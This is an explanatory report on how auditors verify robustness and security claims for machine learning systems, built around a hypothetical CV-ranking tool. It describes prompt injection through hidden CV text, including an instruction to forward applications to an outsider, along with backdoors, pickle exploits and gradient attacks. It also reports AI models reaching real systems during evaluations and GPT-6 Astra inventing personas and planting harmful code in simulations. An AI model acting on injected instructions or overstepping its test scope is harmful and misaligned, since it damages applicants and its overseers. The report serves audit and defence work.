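# Verifiable robustness and security properties of machine learning systems, and how auditors check them

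## What an auditor of a machine learning system is asked to verify

A machine learning program learns its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Banks, hospitals and employers use such programs to make or prepare decisions about people, and an audit is one way to find out whether a program is fit for that role. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI audit as a systematic assessment of a system, its development or its use against specified criteria. Two such criteria are robustness and security. Loosely, a robust system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change, and a secure one withstands people who try to misuse it. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, to be robust and secure.

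Before an auditor can check a system's robustness or security, somebody has to settle what exactly is being claimed, which part of the system the claim concerns and what would count as evidence for it.

### Learned weights in place of written rules

An ordinary program for screening job applications might contain a line that rejects anyone without a driving licence. An auditor can find that line, read it, and work out what it does to every applicant, including future ones.

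A trained model has no such line. Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned coefficients (the weights), adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function. In symbols, one layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the list of input numbers, W is the table of weights, b is a list of learned offsets and σ is the fixed function. The next layer does the same to h. During training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves, and the features that the layers end up responding to come out of this process without anyone coding them by hand.

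The code that runs the network is short and contains almost nothing about hiring. The same code could sort photographs with a different W. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million of them, no one of which need correspond to "driving licence". An auditor can therefore have an exact copy of the entire mechanism and still be unable to tell from reading it how it will treat the next applicant. Nobody wrote a rule that limits how far the output may move when the input changes a little. If such a limit exists, someone has to establish it by testing or by proof.

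### The model and the system around it

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture (the arrangement of the layers), while a system consists of a model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By this definition, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A recital of the AI Act, printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, similarly describes models as essential components of AI systems that need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

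The line between an AI model and an AI system is not fully settled. Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in the documents they reviewed, compared with 43 for "AI model". They trace much of the confusion to the OECD, whose 2024 memorandum uses "model" for a component of a system, for a representation of something and for any function from inputs to outputs. Companies also have an interest in where the line is drawn. When regulators objected to Clearview AI's face recognition system, the company answered that its algorithm and its database of faces were separate components. An auditor who reads "the model is robust" in a contract should therefore ask whether "model" means the weights or the product.

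Many McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants through a chatbot named Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai. In 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried prompt injection on it, sending messages with instructions meant to turn the chatbot against its intended use. According to HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail*, these attempts failed. The researchers then noticed a login link for Paradox.ai staff and got in with "123456" as both username and password. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that 64 million records were exposed, with applicants' names, email addresses and phone numbers. An audit confined to the chatbot's answers could have missed the weak login.

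### A tool that ranks job applications

Suppose a company builds a hiring tool from four parts. A web application accepts each applicant's CV and later shows recruiters a ranked list. A file parser extracts the text from the PDF. A language model converts that text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content. The company downloaded this model from a public repository, where strangers had posted it after training it on general text, and then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on past applications to the company. A small scoring network turns the vector into a score from 0 to 100, and the web application sorts the applicants by score.

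This design is common. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence of parsing, representation, scoring and shortlisting, after which human recruiters make the final decision. Annex III of the AI Act classifies tools that filter job applications as high-risk AI systems, so Article 15 applies to them.

The tool is awkward to audit because the company's engineers can explain the web application they wrote, but not how people outside the company trained the language model, or on what data. Punzi and colleagues point out that a company that builds on somebody else's model remains legally responsible for showing that the whole system complies, even where it cannot get the information it would need to do so.

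### Where robustness and security overlap

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". It defines a system as secure if protections against unauthorised access and use maintain its confidentiality (outsiders cannot read restricted information), integrity (they cannot tamper with data or results) and availability (they cannot put it out of service). NIST is now revising the framework that contains these definitions.

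Some failures of the ranking tool fall under only one of these headings. If a crooked scan of a CV gets a much lower score than a clean copy, the tool lacks robustness, even though nobody has attacked it. Researchers call this natural robustness and distinguish it from adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs altered on purpose to mislead the model (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Vagueness*). If a thief logs in with a guessed password and copies the applicants' addresses, security has failed, even though every score is still correct.

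Robustness and security overlap when someone deliberately alters an input. For example, a job applicant can add white text on a white background to a CV, where the parser reads it but a recruiter can't see it. If the text raises the score, the tool has failed to keep its behaviour under a changed input, and an outsider has tampered with its result. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examines two sets of real CVs from production hiring systems and finds that some applicants hide data, such as skill lists or invented experience, and others hide instructions to the language model.

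Robustness and security overlap, and sources use the terms differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks, uses "robustness" for the ability to withstand security and privacy attacks, which leaves out the crooked scan because it isn't an attack. The AI Act treats robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements. Whether there is an adversary matters more to an auditor than the label, because an adversary calls for a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. The applicant who hides white text wants a better rank, has full control over one PDF, and may only be guessing that a language model will process it. An employee who can edit the training data calls for a very different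 threat model, and a defence against the applicant may not work against the employee.

### From "robust" to a robustness claim

A robustness claim must be specific enough that it could be false. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, it specifies the system or component, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions under which it should do so, and an acceptance criterion for passing. Their example is an image classifier that must maintain a minimum accuracy on pictures with random noise of a stated severity. Evidence for that claim does not show that the classifier is robust to blur or fog.

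A claim about the ranking tool might be that, for at least 99% of last year's applications, an applicant could not move their score by more than 5 points by adding up to 200 words of invisible text to the PDF. The claim would cover version 2.3 of the tool, from upload to ranked list.

If a claim doesn't specify the system being audited, two auditors can test it in good faith and reach opposite results. One might enter text directly into the language model and find that invisible text raises the scores, while the other uploads PDFs and sees no effect because the parser discards invisible text. The version number matters too, because further fine-tuning changes the weights.

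An auditor needs to know which behaviour is supposed to be robust before measuring it. Tamponi and colleagues call this the question of "robustness of what". A 2-point rise in a résumé's score is small, but it may move an applicant up sixty places among 400 similar applicants, so a screening tool could keep its scores nearly steady while its rankings change enough to harm other applicants. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with controlled experiments in which injected self-promotion worked best among similarly qualified candidates.

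People most often leave the conditions of a claim vague, which is also where vagueness does the most harm. Tamponi and colleagues cite a technical report, adopted as a European standard document, that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No system can do this literally, since a résumé screener, for example, cannot perform well when given a blank page instead of a résumé. If the definition is instead taken to exclude unreasonable circumstances, the provider can decide later which circumstances those are, and no test result can count against the claim. Even the narrower phrase "robust to prompt injection" covers too much. In the same résumé experiments, GPT-4o-mini was fairly robust to descriptive self-promotion and more vulnerable to injected instructions. The benefit of injecting also shrank quickly as more candidates did it, so testing with one injecting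 candidate checks a different claim from testing with fifty.

An auditor needs a criterion to draw a conclusion from a measurement. For example, whether an average shift of 3.1 points is acceptable depends on a threshold that somebody must set with the tool's use in mind, preferably before seeing the result.

For changes to an input, mathematics offers a compact way to write the conditions down. Let s(x) be the score of application x, and let U(x) be its perturbation set: all the changed versions of x that the claim covers, in this case every PDF that looks the same on the page and contains up to 200 extra invisible words. The claim for one application is then

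|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ 5 for every x′ in U(x)

and the full claim is that this holds for at least 99% of applications x. The words "for every" carry most of the weight. They let the adversary choose the worst member of the set, which is the usual assumption in the theory of robust learning. Replace them with "for a randomly chosen x′" and the claim becomes far weaker: it now concerns accidents, and most random strings of 200 words would not help anybody get a job. Picking U is a judgement that mathematics cannot make. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) takes as one of its motivations that users are often unsure precisely which perturbations they want protection against. And U covers only part of a threat model. An applicant who also submits thirty fake CVs to push rivals down the list has stepped outside it.

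### What each kind of evidence proves

NIST, following an ISO standard, defines validation as confirmation through "objective evidence" that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. Four kinds of evidence are available for a robustness claim, and they support quite different conclusions.

A counterexample is one input or action that shows a claim to be false. If an auditor produces a PDF whose invisible text raises a score by 30 points, the claim is false for that application, and anyone with access to the tool can confirm this by rerunning the file. The 99% claim is refuted only if the auditor finds such files for more than 1% of applications. A search that finds no counterexample does not show that the claim is true. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ ways to fill 200 places, so the search covers only a tiny fraction of the perturbation set, and its result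 depends as much on the searcher's skill as on the tool.

An auditor can bound a failure rate by random sampling. The auditor draws applications, alters them by some random procedure, counts the failures and calculates an upper bound that the true rate exceeds only with a small, stated probability. The bound holds for the population sampled and the random procedure used. This method suits crooked scans, which occur more or less by chance. A low failure rate on random changes gives little protection against attackers, who search for the rare change that causes a failure.

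A certificate is a proof, sometimes with a stated error probability, that a given perturbation set contains no counterexample. It is the only one of the four that can cover 10⁹⁴⁰ possibilities at once, and it holds against every attack within the set, including those nobody has thought of. It guarantees nothing outside the set, and a certificate for the scoring network does not cover the parser.

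Records of how a company built its system (training logs, descriptions of the data, version histories, lists of who could change what) are evidence for different claims. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik et al., 2024) distinguishes information that developers disclose, which the auditor has to trust, from experiments that the auditor runs on the system, which can also be used to check the disclosures. A reliable log can show whether the company trained on applications it had promised to delete far more directly than any number of queries could, but no log can show that a score will stay within 5 points.

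How much of this an auditor can gather depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access: the auditor can send the system inputs and observe its outputs.
- White-box access: the auditor can inspect the weights and the internal computations.
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor can examine information about training and deployment, such as code, documentation, data and the findings of internal evaluations.

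*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits should require at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. For the ranking tool, access varies by component. The company can provide all the weights of the language model it downloaded, but it may have no evidence to offer about the model's training data.

### Claims about the ranking tool

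A regulator, a customer or a rejected applicant might ask an auditor to check any of the following. The figures are invented.

1. No outsider can read stored applications, change scores or run code on the server through the web application or the file parser.
2. No invisible text of up to 200 words moves an application's score by more than 5 points, even if the applicant knows how the tool filters such text.
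3. When ordinary applicants rescan or reformat their CVs, the score moves by more than 5 points in at most one case in a thousand.
4. No change to the vector within a stated distance moves the output of the scoring network by more than 5 points.
5. The language model contains no backdoor, meaning no hidden behaviour that some trigger, such as an odd phrase in a CV, would set off.
6. Nobody can work out from the tool's scores whether a particular person's application was in the training data, or rebuild the model by sending it queries.
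7. The tool that ranks applicants today is the one that the auditor examined.

Only the claims about invisible text, reformatted CVs and the scoring network come close to having all four parts. The claim about backdoors is hard to fix by redrafting, because its conditions would have to list the possible triggers, and only the person who planted the backdoor knows the trigger.

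## What penetration testing and code review can establish

One claim about the ranking tool, which could apply to any web application, is that no outsider can read stored applications, change scores or run code on the server. Security professionals can examine this claim through penetration testing, in which they attack the system with the owner's permission, and code review, in which they read its source code for flaws. Both are long-established methods in conventional cybersecurity, which protects the software, networks and accounts around a model. They can also settle some questions about the model's files and how the company trained it.

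### A penetration test, step by step

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines penetration testing as testing in which assessors "mimic real-world attacks" to find ways around a system's security features. It divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

Before a penetration test, the company and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which list the systems the testers may attack, the tools they may use, the hours they may work, and the point at which they must stop. They also agree on what access the testers start with. One tester of the ranking tool might get only its web address, while another gets a recruiter's account and tries to obtain an administrator's powers. A test from outside gives little evidence about what a dishonest recruiter could do.

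In discovery, or reconnaissance, testers first find out which machines respond and which programs and versions run on them. They also collect employees' names from public pages, and some search the company's rubbish for passwords on paper. Testers then compare their findings with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience.

In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the vulnerabilities they suspect. Suppose the file parser has a flaw that lets a malformed PDF run a command. The testers upload such a PDF and gain control of the parser's account. That account cannot open the database of applications, but it can read a configuration file that contains the database password. The testers then return to the discovery phase with this new access. According to Scarfone and colleagues, most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities like this, which give an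 attacker more access than any single vulnerability would.

Throughout the test, the testers log each command with its time, tool and target, so that the company can tell their actions from those of a real intruder. Their final report describes the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and recommends fixes. Once the company has made the fixes, the testers attack again. Replaying the original PDF shows only that this one file no longer works, so a useful retest also tries variants of it and checks that the fix has not introduced another vulnerability.

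A successful attack is a counterexample that anyone with access can replay, but a failed attack is harder to interpret. Scarfone and colleagues note that assessors, unlike real attackers, often have to work within fixed time windows, and that administrators sometimes tighten their settings for the test and restore the old ones afterwards. In that case, the report describes a system whose settings were in place only during the test.

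### Scanners and AI red teams

An auditor who receives a "penetration test report" should check that it is not just the output of a vulnerability scanner, a program that identifies the software on each machine and looks it up in a database of known flaws. Scanning is fast, cheap and good at finding missing updates. But scanners raise many false alarms, miss flaws that are not in their database, and rate each flaw separately. For example, a scanner might give low ratings to both an error message that reveals a folder name and an upload form that accepts any file name, while a penetration tester would try using the two together to overwrite the model file.

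AI red teamers attack the model itself, whereas penetration testers mostly attack the software around it. Red teamers send the model inputs meant to produce harmful or wrong outputs, such as a CV with hidden white text. A programmer can remove the parser's flaw by correcting particular lines of code. But if a language model overrates CVs in which applicants praise themselves, no line of code contains the mistake, and after retraining the model may still have the same weakness with other wordings.

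The terminology is confusing. In conventional cybersecurity, a "red team" simulates a determined attacker against a whole organisation, often without warning the staff responsible for detecting attacks.

### Reading the code

Scarfone and colleagues distinguish testing, in which assessors run a system and compare what it does with what it should do, from examination, in which they inspect it. Code review is a form of examination. The reviewer first fixes the exact version of the code and its configuration, then lists every place where outside data enters. For the ranking tool, these include the upload form, the login page, the recruiters' search box and the model file the company downloaded from a public repository.

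A reviewer reading the code manually traces outside data through the program and asks what the programmer assumed about it. For example, the parser might convert each CV by running a system command made up of the word "convert" and the uploaded file's name. An applicant could then put a semicolon and a second command in the file name, and the server would run both. Human reviewers also notice code that runs as written but does the wrong thing. A page might let any recruiter export every employer's applicants, and only someone who knows what recruiters are supposed to see would recognize the mistake.

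Static analysis automates part of this work by using a program to examine code without running it. One common technique, taint analysis, marks all outside data as suspect, tracks it through the code and raises an alarm if it can reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command, without first passing through a cleaning step. Because of the halting problem, no tool can do this perfectly for every possible program. Some tools therefore report every flow that might be dangerous, including many that can never occur, while others report only likely problems and miss some real ones. If a tool of the first kind reports nothing, the reviewer has confirmed the absence of one class of flaw, provided that the tool models the programming language correctly. An empty report from the second kind doesn't confirm this, since the tool may have missed a real flaw.

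Dependency checks cover the code that the company did not write. A machine learning application may import hundreds of packages, many only because other packages depend on them. The reviewer lists them all with their exact versions, looks each one up in a vulnerability database, and checks that the build process cannot later fetch a different version unnoticed.

### Which properties the two practices can confirm

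The table below applies both practices to nine properties of a machine learning system. It assumes that the reviewed code is the code that runs. This assumption needs separate evidence, such as attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which program it is running.

| Property | Penetration test | Review of code and configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Can only refute it | Can confirm it if every request passes through one check |
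| Isolation between customers | Can only refute it | Can confirm it for stored records, but not for what a shared model has learned |
| Protection of stored weights | Can only refute it | Can confirm who has permission to read them today, but not that nobody copied them earlier |
| Safe loading of model files | Can only refute it | Can confirm it, given a safe file format and a sound library |
| Safe dependencies | Can only refute it | Can confirm that no package has a known flaw on the day of the check |
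| Signed model files | Can refute it by getting the tool to load an altered file | Can confirm that the tool rejects altered files |
| Query limits | Can confirm the limit on the route tested | Can confirm it if all routes share one counter |
| Logging | Can confirm it for the actions the testers took | Can confirm that the code writes a record, but not that anyone reads it |
| Same preprocessing in training and use | Can only refute it, by running the same files through both | Can confirm it if both use the same version of the same function |

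Model files deserve attention because they look like harmless data but can run code when loaded. Many developers save models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading a pickle file runs those instructions, and they can call any function on the machine, including one that sends its passwords to an attacker. The usual remedy is a format such as safetensors, which holds only arrays of numbers and their labels. A reviewer can search for every place where the ranking tool loads a model and confirm that it accepts only this format.

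Such confirmations depend on the software underneath. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a setting that is meant to make loading pickle files safe by accepting only weights. In April 2025 its maintainers disclosed that in versions up to 2.5.1 a crafted file could run code even with the setting on. A reviewer who checked a company's code a month earlier and correctly found that it used the setting in one of those versions would have been wrong to conclude that loading the files was safe.

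To sign a model file, the publisher computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The tool checks the signature with the matching public key before loading the file. If the check succeeds, nobody has altered the file since the holder of the key signed it. This protects the company against a tampered download, but the weights may already have been bad when they were signed, for example because the publisher trained the model on poisoned data.

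To test isolation between customers, the auditor stores an application with an unusual made-up name under one employer, then searches for it from another employer's account, through every page and export function. Code review provides stronger evidence if the database itself attaches an employer to each record and refuses requests from any other employer, because the rule then applies even if a programmer forgets to check. Review can also show that the vendor trained a scoring network on both employers' applications, but neither method can establish whether one employer can extract the other's data from the scores, because that depends on the network's weights.

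A query limit restricts how often one user may query the model, which slows down anyone searching for a weakness by trial and error. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a review in which a team at Microsoft had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. Even attackers who knew the code and the model thoroughly seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so the team suggests that systems stop responding after several "wrong" inputs. To check a limit of 100 queries an hour, an auditor sends 101. The auditor should also try a second account and the mobile app, since programmers often apply a limit to only one way of reaching the model. These tests don't establish whether 100 is low enough.

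Penetration testers can check a company's logging by comparing their own record of what they did with what the company noticed. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes similar exercises on a larger scale, in which red teams from the US cybersecurity agency CISA gained control of central account systems at two organisations. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the first intrusion. Even perfect logs would not have helped the other team if nobody was looking at them.

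The last row of the table concerns robustness more than security. The company may have trained the scoring network on text from one PDF library and then switched to a faster one for live use. If the new library reads two-column CVs straight across the page, the network receives scrambled sentences unlike those in its training data. Every component works as its maker intended, but applicants with two-column CVs get worse scores. A reviewer with the code can spot the two libraries in minutes. Without it, an auditor might need a large sample of CVs to notice the problem, and would still have to guess the cause.

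### Published reviews of machine learning software

The security company Trail of Bits published an early review of this kind, *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023). The team used manual code review and static analysis to examine YOLOv7, a popular open-source system that finds objects in images, and reported 11 vulnerabilities. Some were familiar from other software. For example, YOLOv7 loaded pickle files and executed text from its configuration files as code, so anyone who could supply such a file could take over the machine.

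Another finding, specific to machine learning, concerned how PyTorch converts models for faster use. One method, called "tracing", runs the model on one sample input and records the operations it performs. If the model's code contains a branch ("if the image is large, do this, otherwise that"), PyTorch records only the branch the sample took. The converted model may then behave differently from the original on other images. YOLOv7's code had switched off the automatic check that can catch such differences. The reviewers did not need to interpret the model's weights to find that its behaviour could change between development and use.

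More recent work suggests that these old mistakes spread easily. *ShadowMQ* (2025), by Avi Lumelsky of Oligo Security, describes a flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running language models. The program unpacked pickle data that arrived over a network connection, so an attacker who could reach the connection could run code on the server. Oligo's researchers then found the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, all of which companies use to serve models, because developers had copied code from one project to the next. Code review is best at finding this kind of flaw, because once reviewers know the dangerous function, they can find every other use of it with a text search.

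Flaws can also arise between components that each work correctly. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the way ordinary code combined the outputs of several models. In one pattern, a model that should have rejected invalid inputs let them through, and later models processed data they weren't designed to handle. An audit of the ranking tool should therefore include the few lines of code that connect its parts. For example, if the parser returns empty text for a damaged PDF, someone needs to have decided what score that text gets.

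### Whether review can reach learned behaviour

A common argument holds that penetration testing and code review don't check what matters about a model. According to this argument, code review works because programmers write a program's behaviour into its code, but it cannot verify a model because the model's behaviour comes from training.

Code review works to the extent that an ordinary program has narrow places through which every relevant action must pass, such as the function that checks permissions before each database request. Reviewers look for such a place and make sure that nothing can bypass it, rather than working out everything that a million lines of code might do.

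Nobody can work out how a model will behave by reading its weights. Evtimov and colleagues observe that reviewers can split ordinary software into small units and reason about each one, but the smallest unit in machine learning is the model itself, which is already too complex to reason about in this way.

The argument establishes only that code review cannot verify claims that depend on the values of the weights, such as the claim that invisible text never changes a score by more than 5 points. Code review can still verify claims about how the weights were produced and claims that hold for any weights.

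A reviewer can also examine the training pipeline, the ordinary code that selects data, prepares it and runs the training. The review can establish whether the script leaves out applicants who have asked the company to delete their data, whether it keeps the applications for final testing separate from those for training, and who can start a run. It may also uncover errors that produce no warning. For example, the script might skip any CV it cannot decode and keep no record of having done so. If the decoder fails on certain accented letters, the network is trained without the applicants who have those letters in their names. The code is enough to prove this omission, but finding out how much it changed the scores requires measurement.

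For claims that hold whatever the weights are, a little notation helps. Let f(x) be the number that the scoring network produces for application x, and let g be the ordinary code that turns this number into the published score. If g sends every possible number into some permitted set A, then

g(f(x)) is in A for every x

and this remains true if somebody retrains f, poisons it or replaces it with another network. The reviewer needs to read only g.

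The ranking tool might contain the Python line `score = min(100, max(y, 0))`, where y is the network's output as an ordinary Python number. This line keeps every score between 0 and 100. A careful reviewer will also check what happens if y is "not a number", a value that results from invalid arithmetic such as subtracting infinity from infinity. Python treats any `<` or `>` comparison with this value as false, so `max` keeps it and `min` then returns 100. An applicant whose CV makes the network output this value therefore goes to the top of the list. The range claim is still true in this case, which shows why the permitted set must be chosen with care.

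### Limits in ordinary code: CaMeL

Keeping a score between 0 and 100 is modestly useful, but the same idea is more valuable when a language model can act, such as by sending emails or editing records, because prompt injection can then do real damage. For example, a recruiter might ask an assistant to invite the five best applicants to an interview, and one CV might contain a hidden instruction to forward all applications to an outside address. A model that reads the request and the CVs together may follow the hidden instruction.

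Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, propose a system called CaMeL that separates the two. One language model receives only the recruiter's request and writes a short program to rank the applicants, take the first five, look up their addresses and send each an invitation. A second language model reads the CVs and extracts information from them, but it cannot use tools, and its output enters the program as a value. An interpreter written in ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against a policy before carrying it out. The policy might allow an applicant's data to go only to that applicant or to staff.

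The hidden instruction can still manipulate the model that reads the CV, but that model cannot add a step to the program. If it returns the outsider's address instead of the applicant's, the interpreter can detect that the address came from an untrusted document and block the email. Whether injected text can send applications to outsiders now depends on the interpreter and the policy, both of which a reviewer can read.

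Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which AI assistants use tools such as email and online banking. An assistant protected by CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, the system keeps asking users for permission, and people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

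CaMeL only partly protects the ranking tool, because it controls what the system does with information but does not check whether the information is correct. If a CV causes the reading model to report that the applicant has twenty years of experience, the program accepts the false number as a legitimate value and moves the applicant into the first five. Auditors therefore still need to test the model itself to check the claim about invisible text and scores. Review of such a design can address the customer's worries about unauthorised actions but not those about bad judgements, so an auditor should separate the two.

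Limits outside the model are also easier to update. Evtimov and colleagues found that replacing a deployed model is slow, because other code comes to depend on the distribution of its outputs. They recommend leaving the model unchanged and guarding it with separate defences, which engineers can update quickly when a new attack appears. The reviewer then has a small code change to read, whereas a retrained model would have to be tested again from the beginning.

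### How a clean test goes out of date

Whether a penetration test comes back clean depends on the skill of the testers as well as the security of the system. Attackers may improve over the years even if the system stays the same.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, provided an unusually clear case in December 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which AI models can practise attacks. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers worked through the likely threats and had the security design reviewed, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped with the review, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network had three separately administered groups of Windows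 machines and accounts, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, and software on the machines to detect attacks. Each AI model began with network access but no account, and was told only to obtain the stored form of the administrator's password for the research section.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

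If a company with this network had used GPT-5.6 Sol as its penetration tester, it would have received a clean report after every attempt. Those reports would have accurately described what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, but a newer model would then have broken into the unchanged network for less than many consultants charge for an hour.

Zorz lists several conditions in AISI's test that favoured the attacker. The models ran without their usual safeguards. No security staff watched the network or responded to alarms, one of Windows' stronger password protections was off, and the machines lacked recent updates. A mistake in a router's configuration also let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could skip a stage the designers had meant them to go through. The result does not establish that a company with alert defenders would be as easy to break into. The router mistake does illustrate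 a weakness of design review, because the network as built differed from the design the experts had approved.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a different result for one of these models. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The evaluations used different targets, so their findings do not contradict each other. Still, anyone who had read only Irregular's conclusion might have been too confident about a network like Zero Energy. A security report therefore needs to define "hardened" as carefully as a contract needs to define "robust".

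Some clean results stay useful longer than others. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen these attacks increase since September 2026, but that the agency has observed no new weaknesses among those involved. A finding that no account has a default password is useful for as long as it remains true, however skilled attackers become, but a new model can suddenly invalidate a finding that a break-in is possible in theory but would take a team of experts several months.

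In 2008, Scarfone and colleagues thought that a penetration test once a year might be enough, because testing was expensive and could disrupt the systems under test. AI has since made testing cheaper, though testers can still crash a live system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when one of them fails. For the ranking tool, a penetration test report could list the version tested (2.3), the date, and the testers' starting position, tools and budget. The report would lapse when the company releases version 2.4, somebody publishes a flaw in a dependency, or a much stronger attacking model becomes available.

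### AI systems as penetration testers

If attackers use such models, auditors have reason to use them too. The models are cheap enough to run after every release, and they can do more than check software against a list of known flaws. Zorz reports that in Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses about the target services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026) covers a similar result for the software inside internet-connected devices.

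An AI tester may fail to break in for reasons other than good security, though. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, but a company that uses the public version of a model may get a clean report because the model refused to attack. The report should state whether the model refused or tried and failed. The time allowed also matters, because the median successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. An auditor who stopped it after a working day would probably have recorded the network as secure.

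The rules of engagement are also harder to enforce with AI testers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes separate tests that touched no real systems, in which the model invented false personas and slipped harmful code into mock-ups of public software projects. A human tester who finds a password for a supplier's server knows to stop and call the client, but an AI tester may not, so it is safer to make the server unreachable. The auditor can run the test on a copy of the ranking tool with invented applicants, no internet access and no working passwords for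 anything else, which again enforces the limit outside the model.

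## Testing resistance to adversarial inputs

A reviewer can read the code around the ranking tool's model, but the effect of invisible text on a score depends on the model's weights. Auditors therefore have to attack the model itself by searching for an altered input that makes it fail. Most of the methods come from research on image classifiers, where researchers can define failure exactly and have spent more than a decade learning how such tests go wrong.

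### Accuracy under the worst input

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that the model makes a mistake. Take a classifier f and an image x whose correct label is y. As before, the perturbation set U(x) contains every altered version of x that the claim covers. The classifier is robust on x if it gives the label y to all of them. Its adversarial robustness, or robust accuracy, is the share of images for which this holds:

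robust accuracy = P( f(x′) = y for every x′ in U(x) )

P is the probability over images from ordinary use. If U(x) contains only x, the formula gives ordinary accuracy, which researchers call clean accuracy.

Researchers often write the same idea with a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, judge a model by its average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

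E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ in U(x)

If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this equals 1 minus the robust accuracy. The maximum is inside the average because the attacker sees each image before picking the change that makes L largest for that image.

For images, the most common perturbation set limits how far each colour value may move. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs, testers usually let each value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, and each value can take up to 17 whole-number settings within the limit, so the set contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images.

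Randomly sampling the inputs an attacker could choose reveals little about the worst of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A test of adversarial robustness therefore has to search actively for inputs that make the system fail.

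### How a gradient attack works

The most popular search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name is a little misleading, because the attack makes the loss go up.) It needs white-box access, since it uses the model's internal computations. For one image, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random member of the perturbation set. A colour value of 120, for example, may start anywhere from 112 to 128. Say it starts at 125.
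2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which tells the tester, for each of the 3,072 values, whether a slight increase would make the model's answer better or worse.
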